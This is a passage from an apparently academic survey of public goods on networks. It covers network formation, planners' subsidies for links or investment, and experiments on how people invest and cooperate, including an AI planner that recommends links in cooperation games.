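Whether this lowers welfare depends on who else can form links. If only the hubs can, three leaves must start investing and welfare falls, as before. If the leaves can also form links, each of the three can instead pay 0.1 to link to the hub that still invests, so that all eight people end up in a single star with one investor. Counting the cost of every link, welfare is then 6.8, compared with 6.4 in the planner's two separate stars.

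In these examples, one person can open a link without the other's consent. If consent were required, a hub that gains nothing from a new link might refuse it. Kinateder and Merlino show in their 2017 model that every strict equilibrium remains an equilibrium when both people must agree to a link, provided they can divide its price between them. The person who wants the link can then pay slightly more than the full price, so that the other person gains by agreeing.

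A link is fragile when one side gains nothing from it. In another example from Fixary and colleagues, a researcher neither gains nor loses from working with a colleague who benefits from the collaboration. A collaboration of any strength is stable, since the researcher has no reason to reduce it. But if a second project takes up even a little of the researcher's time, the collaboration becomes a burden, and the researcher ends it. A planner who introduces two people should therefore check that both gain from the link.

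### Paying for links or for investment

A planner could also subsidise links and leave people to choose them. Dasaratha and Shah (2026), in *Network Interventions*, compare this with paying for investment when investments are complements, as when students learn more from studying if their friends study too. Each person i chooses how much effort h_ij to put into the link with j, and the strength of the link is the sum of both people's efforts. In equilibrium, when this effort is positive,

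h_ij = (κ x_i x_j + s_ij + σ_ij) / f_ij

Here κ is the strength of the complementarity, s_ij is the value of the link for its own sake, σ_ij is the subsidy, and f_ij measures how quickly the cost of effort rises.

Let κ = 0.1 and f_ij = 1, with no link subsidy. If two students like each other's company a little (s_ij = 0.1) and both study 2 units, each puts 0.5 into the link. If the planner pays them to study 3 units, each puts in 1, so the link becomes twice as strong even though the planner pays only for studying. If they dislike each other's company (s_ij = −1), they form no link in either case.

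Dasaratha and Shah prove that if s_ij is zero or more, the best plan never subsidises the link between i and j. If s_ij is negative and i and j are linked, the best plan subsidises both their investments only if it also subsidises their link. If people instead form links without thinking about the later investments, and value links enough for their own sake, the planner should subsidise only links. These plans aim to raise investment, or any other measure that increases with everyone's investment, so they do not necessarily maximise welfare.

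The theorem does not cover substitutes, but subsidising investment can work better than subsidising links there too. In the earlier example, five people with logarithmic benefits form no links at k = 1.2. The planner can either subsidise links until they cost people only 0.9, or pay one person 0.8 for each unit invested. The welfare figures below include the full cost of links and investment. Subsidies cancel out because the people receive what the planner pays.

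| Policy | Investment | Links | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 by each person | 0 | 1.93 |
| Link subsidy | 1 by the hub | 4 | 1.13 |
| Investment subsidy for one person | 9 by the hub | 4 | 9.23 |

The link subsidy makes things worse, because each link costs 1.2 and saves only one unit of investment. The investment subsidy makes a link to the hub worth 4.2 to each of the others, so they pay for their own links.

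Allmis and Merlino (2023), in *A Model of Polarization on Social Media*, reach a similar conclusion about a network with two public goods, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news. Users choose how much of each to produce and whom to follow, and only the follower benefits from the link. User i's payoff is

U_i = t_i b(x_i + x̄_i) + (1 − t_i) b(y_i + ȳ_i) − c(x_i + y_i) − k × (number of people i follows)

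where x_i and y_i are the amounts i produces, x̄_i and ȳ_i are the amounts i gets from others, and t_i, between 0 and 1, is i's taste for the first good. People want to follow users with similar tastes, but also users who produce a lot, and these may be different people.

There are two kinds of equilibrium. In an independent equilibrium, the people whom others follow do not follow one another. In a collaborative equilibrium, two of these people are linked and supply the others together, and at least one of the two has moderate tastes. Collaborative equilibria exist only when link costs are intermediate and moderates want enough news in total to be useful sources.

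Cheaper links can lower welfare. In the equilibrium with the highest welfare, people with extreme tastes are the main sources of content when links are expensive. At intermediate costs, moderates also become sources, which raises welfare and reduces polarisation, meaning the differences in what people consume. If links become cheaper still, the moderates stop producing and follow extreme sources instead, so welfare falls and polarisation rises, even though the platform treats everyone alike. Allmis and Merlino find that link subsidies mostly change who sees what and have little effect on welfare, whereas payments for content can raise welfare substantially by changing who produces. With a small budget, the platform should pay users who already produce a lot. With a larger one, it should favour those who attract people with different tastes, even if they produce less.

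## What people do in experiments

Experimenters test these predictions by paying people to play games with one of two kinds of payoff. In Bramoullé and Kranton's game, even selfish players invest, so self-interest can explain a contribution. In a linear game, like the ordinary public goods game with its common pot, selfish players give nothing on any network, so contributions need another explanation, such as generosity.

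### Four people on a fixed network

In *Network Structure and Strategic Investments*, Rosenkranz and Weitzel (2011) tested Bramoullé and Kranton's game (δ = 1) with 300 students at Utrecht University. They played in groups of four, for 20 rounds on each network, and the experiment covered all six ways of connecting four people. The payoffs were the logarithmic ones used earlier, 2 ln(1 + z) minus 1 per unit invested, multiplied by about 36 to give points. Players could invest any amount from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They saw the whole network, kept the same position throughout, and learned after each round what all four had invested.

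The table leaves out the first five rounds, which Rosenkranz and Weitzel treat as practice.

| Network | Rounds exactly in equilibrium | Rounds within 0.1 of one | Average investment, by number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 0.5% | 2.1% | one: 0.51; two: 0.39 |
| Star | 4.7% | 5.8% | one: 0.56; three: 0.34 |
| Circle | 0.4% | 1.8% | two: 0.36 |
| Triangle with a fourth person linked to one corner | 1.3% | 3.4% | one: 0.56; two: 0.34; three: 0.33 |
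| Circle with one diagonal link | 2.3% | 3.3% | two: 0.37; three: 0.30 |
| Complete network | 5.4% | 16.0% | three: 0.29 |

Overall, groups were exactly in equilibrium in 2.4 per cent of rounds. Rosenkranz and Weitzel point out that this is far more than chance would produce if all 101 amounts were equally likely, but people often choose 0 or 1. On the star, 16 per cent of investments were 0 and 27 per cent were 1. Four players drawing independently from the investments made there would reach an equilibrium about 0.4 per cent of the time, so the observed 4.7 per cent, though low, still suggests some coordination. Only 27 per cent of decisions were within 0.1 of the best reply to what the neighbours had invested in the previous round.

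When groups reached an equilibrium, it was usually one that should be stable in theory. On the star, it was always the one in which the leaves invest, rather than the one in which only the hub does. On the circle, no group reached the equal split. An equilibrium should be stable if every free rider has at least two investing neighbours. Groups stayed in exactly the same equilibrium for three or more rounds only five times, always in one of this kind. Four of these were on the star, where the stable equilibrium has the lower welfare.

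The number of neighbours predicted investment much better than equilibrium did. After allowing for differences between groups and networks, Rosenkranz and Weitzel estimate that people with one neighbour invested about 0.25 more than people with two, and people with three neighbours about 0.10 less. Well-connected people also earned more. The hub of the star earned 66 points a round, compared with 24 for each leaf. Galeotti and colleagues predicted this pattern for people who know only their own degree. The students could see the whole network, but Rosenkranz and Weitzel think they often behaved as if they could not. Attitudes to risk, measured with a lottery and a questionnaire, made no difference.

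There is some evidence of the same free riding outside the laboratory. Rosenkranz and Weitzel cite a 1995 study by Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig, which found that farmers tended to experiment less with a new technology when their neighbours experimented more. Shared soil, weather and prices are unlikely to explain this result, because they would normally make neighbouring farmers behave alike.

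Some of the departures from equilibrium look like generosity. The hub of the star invested 0.34 on average, even though the leaves together invested about 1.7, which was already more than the hub wanted. Rezaei, Rosenkranz and colleagues note that people in ordinary public goods groups give more, and share the burden more equally, than selfish players would. On the star, sharing the burden would mean that the hub invests something and the leaves less than 1 each, which is what happened. But the hub may also have made mistakes. Since nobody can invest less than zero, a player who should invest nothing can only err by investing too much, and that looks the same as generosity.

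On the complete network, the average payoff fell from above 50 points in the first round to below 35 in the last, compared with 41 in equilibrium. For the first-round payoff to be that high, total investment must have averaged at least 1.4, whereas selfish players would invest 1 between them. Declining generosity alone cannot explain why the average then fell below 41, because a selfish player who expects too little investment from the others makes up the difference. People with two or three neighbours cut their investments sharply in the last five rounds, apparently each relying on the others, while people with one neighbour kept investing. Over all networks, payoffs were 12 per cent below those in the best equilibrium.

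Groups came close to equilibrium more often in later rounds on the star and the complete network, but not on the other four networks. Some groups played 40 rounds on the complete network, and they did not improve further in the second half.

### Yes-or-no choices

People come much closer to equilibrium when a game has only one. *Experimental Games on Networks* (Charness, Feri and colleagues, 2014) studied yes-or-no investments, which were substitutes in some games and complements in others. Some participants knew the network, while others had incomplete information about a network drawn at random. Whenever the game had a single equilibrium, play closely resembled it. The Utrecht students had a harder task because they chose among 101 options instead of two, and every network had several equilibria.

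In games with several equilibria, the outcome depended on how connected and clustered the network was and on how many neighbours each person had. Participants strongly favoured outcomes with a high total payoff, but they would give up a small part of it to reduce their risk of a loss.

This risk matters most when investments are complements. Investing is then safe only if enough neighbours also invest, which depends on their own neighbours. People who knew the network typically coordinated on a demanding but efficient equilibrium, and Charness and colleagues found that uncertainty about the network made this considerably harder. In theory, though, limited knowledge can simplify a game by removing equilibria, as it does in the best-shot game.

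### When players choose their own links

*Endogenous network formation in local public goods* (Chen, Lane and McDonald, 2025) tests Kinateder and Merlino's model, in which people differ in their costs or valuations and choose both how much to produce and whom to link to. The plan in the study's registration, which has the same title (Chen, 2023), was to recruit 304 students from two universities for 12 versions of the game, most with 24 to 32 students. The researchers ran the experiment in 2021, before registering it, so the registration does not show which analyses they had planned in advance.

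As predicted, the students formed networks with a core of producers and a periphery of people who linked to them. This supports the idea that a few people do most of the investing because they differ from the rest, and not just because somebody has to. But the students often produced more and formed more links than predicted. Extra production can raise welfare in this model, because investors ignore the benefit to others, but extra links can waste money, and the two together sometimes reduced efficiency. Behaviour moved closer to the equilibrium with repetition, so at least part of the excess was probably error and not a lasting wish to be generous.

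When everyone is identical, the hub has the worst position, as in the earlier star of five people with logarithmic benefits and links that cost 0.5. In *Competition for Status Creates Superstars* (2020), van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram examined what happens when people receive money for every incoming link, as a stand-in for status. The experiment varied this payment and the group size.

Suppose the payment on that star is 0.5 per link. The hub's payoff then rises from 0.39 to 2.39, while each leaf gets 0.89, so each leaf would rather be the hub. Like the gifts considered earlier, the payments give the hub no reason to invest more in a single round. But in a repeated game, the leaves can switch to a rival that invests more. The hub stays better off than the leaves until it invests 2.5, where everyone's payoff is about 2.01. Welfare, excluding the payments, would then rise from 3.93 to 8.03.

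The experiment supports this mechanism. Competition for status led the person in the core to invest more, which benefited the whole group. Van Leeuwen and colleagues call such a person a superstar, the hub of a star that is more efficient than the one self-interest would produce in a single round. They used two control treatments to reject concern for others as the cause, so high investment that looks like altruism can be a way of keeping a profitable position. *Superstars need Social Benefits*, an earlier version of the study by van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram, also found that payments for incoming links helped groups settle into equilibrium networks.

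### Linear games, where selfish players give nothing

In *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, Suri and Watts (2010) ran 113 online experiments with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In the network experiments, 24 players with five neighbours each played ten rounds. In every round, each player received 10 points and decided how many to give. Each point given returned 0.4 to the giver and 0.4 to each neighbour, so the giver lost 0.6 and the neighbours gained 2 in total.

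People gave, though less as the rounds went on. Suri and Watts compared five networks, ranging from four separate, fully connected groups of six to a network with random links. Across 23 experiments, the shape of the network had no significant effect on giving in any round. Everyone had the same number of neighbours, so the experiments could not show whether that number affects giving.

These players were not selfish. Selfish players would also have given the same amount on every network, but that amount would have been zero. In 30 further experiments, Suri and Watts replaced four of the 24 players with computer players that always gave 10 points or always gave nothing, without telling the others. People gave more when they had a generous computer player as a neighbour and less when they had a selfish one. Economists call this conditional cooperation. In this game, a neighbour's gift does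 not change what a player earns from giving a point, so the payoffs make investments neither substitutes nor complements. People treated them as complements because of their own preferences.

This explains why tightly knit groups did no better. If a person's neighbours are also linked to each other, they reinforce low contributions as readily as high ones, and the two effects cancel out.

Generosity also did not spread far. In another 20 experiments, Suri and Watts placed the generous computer players in adjacent pairs. People with two of them as neighbours gave more than people with none but less than people with one, so having too many generous neighbours seems to encourage free riding. People two links away from a computer player gave slightly less than people in the same positions did when all the players were human. An earlier analysis by James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis had suggested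 that cooperation spreads across three links, but in their data, groups changed members after every round. Suri and Watts conclude that a planner who pays people to set an example should spread them out. In four of their five networks, the extra giving by the other players was worth more than that by the four computer players.

Some people played as many as 40 games over several months and still gave as much on average as newcomers, so inexperience does not explain why people gave. If giving were a mistake that people learn to avoid, it should have declined from one game to the next, as it did from round to round within each game.

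Conditional cooperation works differently when links can change. *Contagion of cooperation in static and fluid social networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues) reports that in networks that change more, selfish behaviour spreads between neighbours but cooperation does not. People in these networks are fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours do. Jordan and colleagues suggest that these people hope to attract new partners, much as van Leeuwen's superstars compete for links.

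People also choose partners by group identity, not just by what they give. In *Social Identity in Network Formation* (2024), Chen, Lane and McDonald let members of divided societies add and delete links and play a public goods game within their networks. People favoured their own group, and societies that began segregated stayed more segregated than those that began integrated. Making it easier to move between networks reduced integration. People expelled others out of hostility to the other group when movement was easy, but expelled free riders when it was hard.

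### An AI planner that recommends links

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained an AI system to act as a planner who can recommend links but cannot impose them. Groups of 16 people played 15 rounds for real money, without knowing how many rounds there would be. In each round a player either invested, which cost 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.1, or abstained. With d_i for person i's degree, the payoff in a round is

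U_i = 0.1 n_i − 0.05 d_i x_i

Unlike in the basic yes-or-no game, investors in this game get no benefit from their own investment, and their cost rises with the number of neighbours. The investment degree set D_i is therefore empty for everyone who has a neighbour. Kempe and colleagues look for links that make investment an equilibrium, but no such links exist in a single round of this game. The planner has to rely instead on people's willingness to cooperate and their hopes for later rounds.

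McKee and colleagues trained the planner by trial and error on simulated players, whose behaviour they had fitted to data from human groups. After each round, the planner received the whole network and everyone's latest choice, and recommended links to make or break. They compared it with three simpler planners. On average, 69.5 per cent of players invested at the start.

| Planner | Groups | Share investing in the last round |
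|---|---|---|
| Recommends no changes | 11 | 42.8% |
| Recommends changes at random | 13 | 57.0% |
| Links investors to each other and separates them from abstainers | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained AI planner | 13 | 77.7% |

The AI planner almost always recommended links between investors and advised abstainers to break links with each other. Early in the game it also recommended many links between investors and abstainers, but later increasingly advised breaking them. Abstainers ended up at the edge of the network with a few neighbours, nearly all of whom invested.

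McKee and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that copied this pattern, using only the latest choices and the round number. With 224 new participants, it worked about as well as the AI planner, so the AI was needed only to find the strategy. They also tested whether the large number of links was responsible for the cooperation, using two other rules. One created about as many links as the AI planner but ignored people's choices, the other created as many as possible, and cooperation fell under both.

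Under the AI planner, abstainers began to invest even though their average payoff never fell below that of investors, so money does not explain the change. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness or a wish to conform played a part, which fits the conditional cooperation in Suri and Watts's experiments.

Placing free riders among investors might fail with the basic model's payoffs. In the best-shot game, someone whose neighbours all invest gains nothing by investing too. The placement would then only make free riding more attractive, unless the wish to do one's share outweighed self-interest.

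The strategy also depends on which abstainers the planner links to investors. Zhu (2026), in *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions*, notes that in an earlier experiment, linking the two groups at random reduced cooperation, because the investors lost more than the abstainers gained. Zhu looked for a way to tell abstainers apart in data from 80 online sessions with 1,462 participants. They played ten rounds of a similar game, in which an investor gave 50 units to each neighbour, who received 100. After each round, a random 30 per cent of pairs could make or break a link.

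People who took longer to decide were more likely to change their minds. When an abstainer took about 2.7 times as long, the odds of investing in the next round were 44 per cent higher. For an investor, the same delay went with 24 per cent lower odds of investing again. Zhu reads a slow decision as a sign that the two options seem almost equally good. If so, some of the switching in these games comes from people who are nearly indifferent, rather than from random error. This is only an association, since the experimenters did not vary how long people took. It also suggests a difficulty for a planner, because slow abstainers were more likely than fast ones to start investing but less willing to accept new links.
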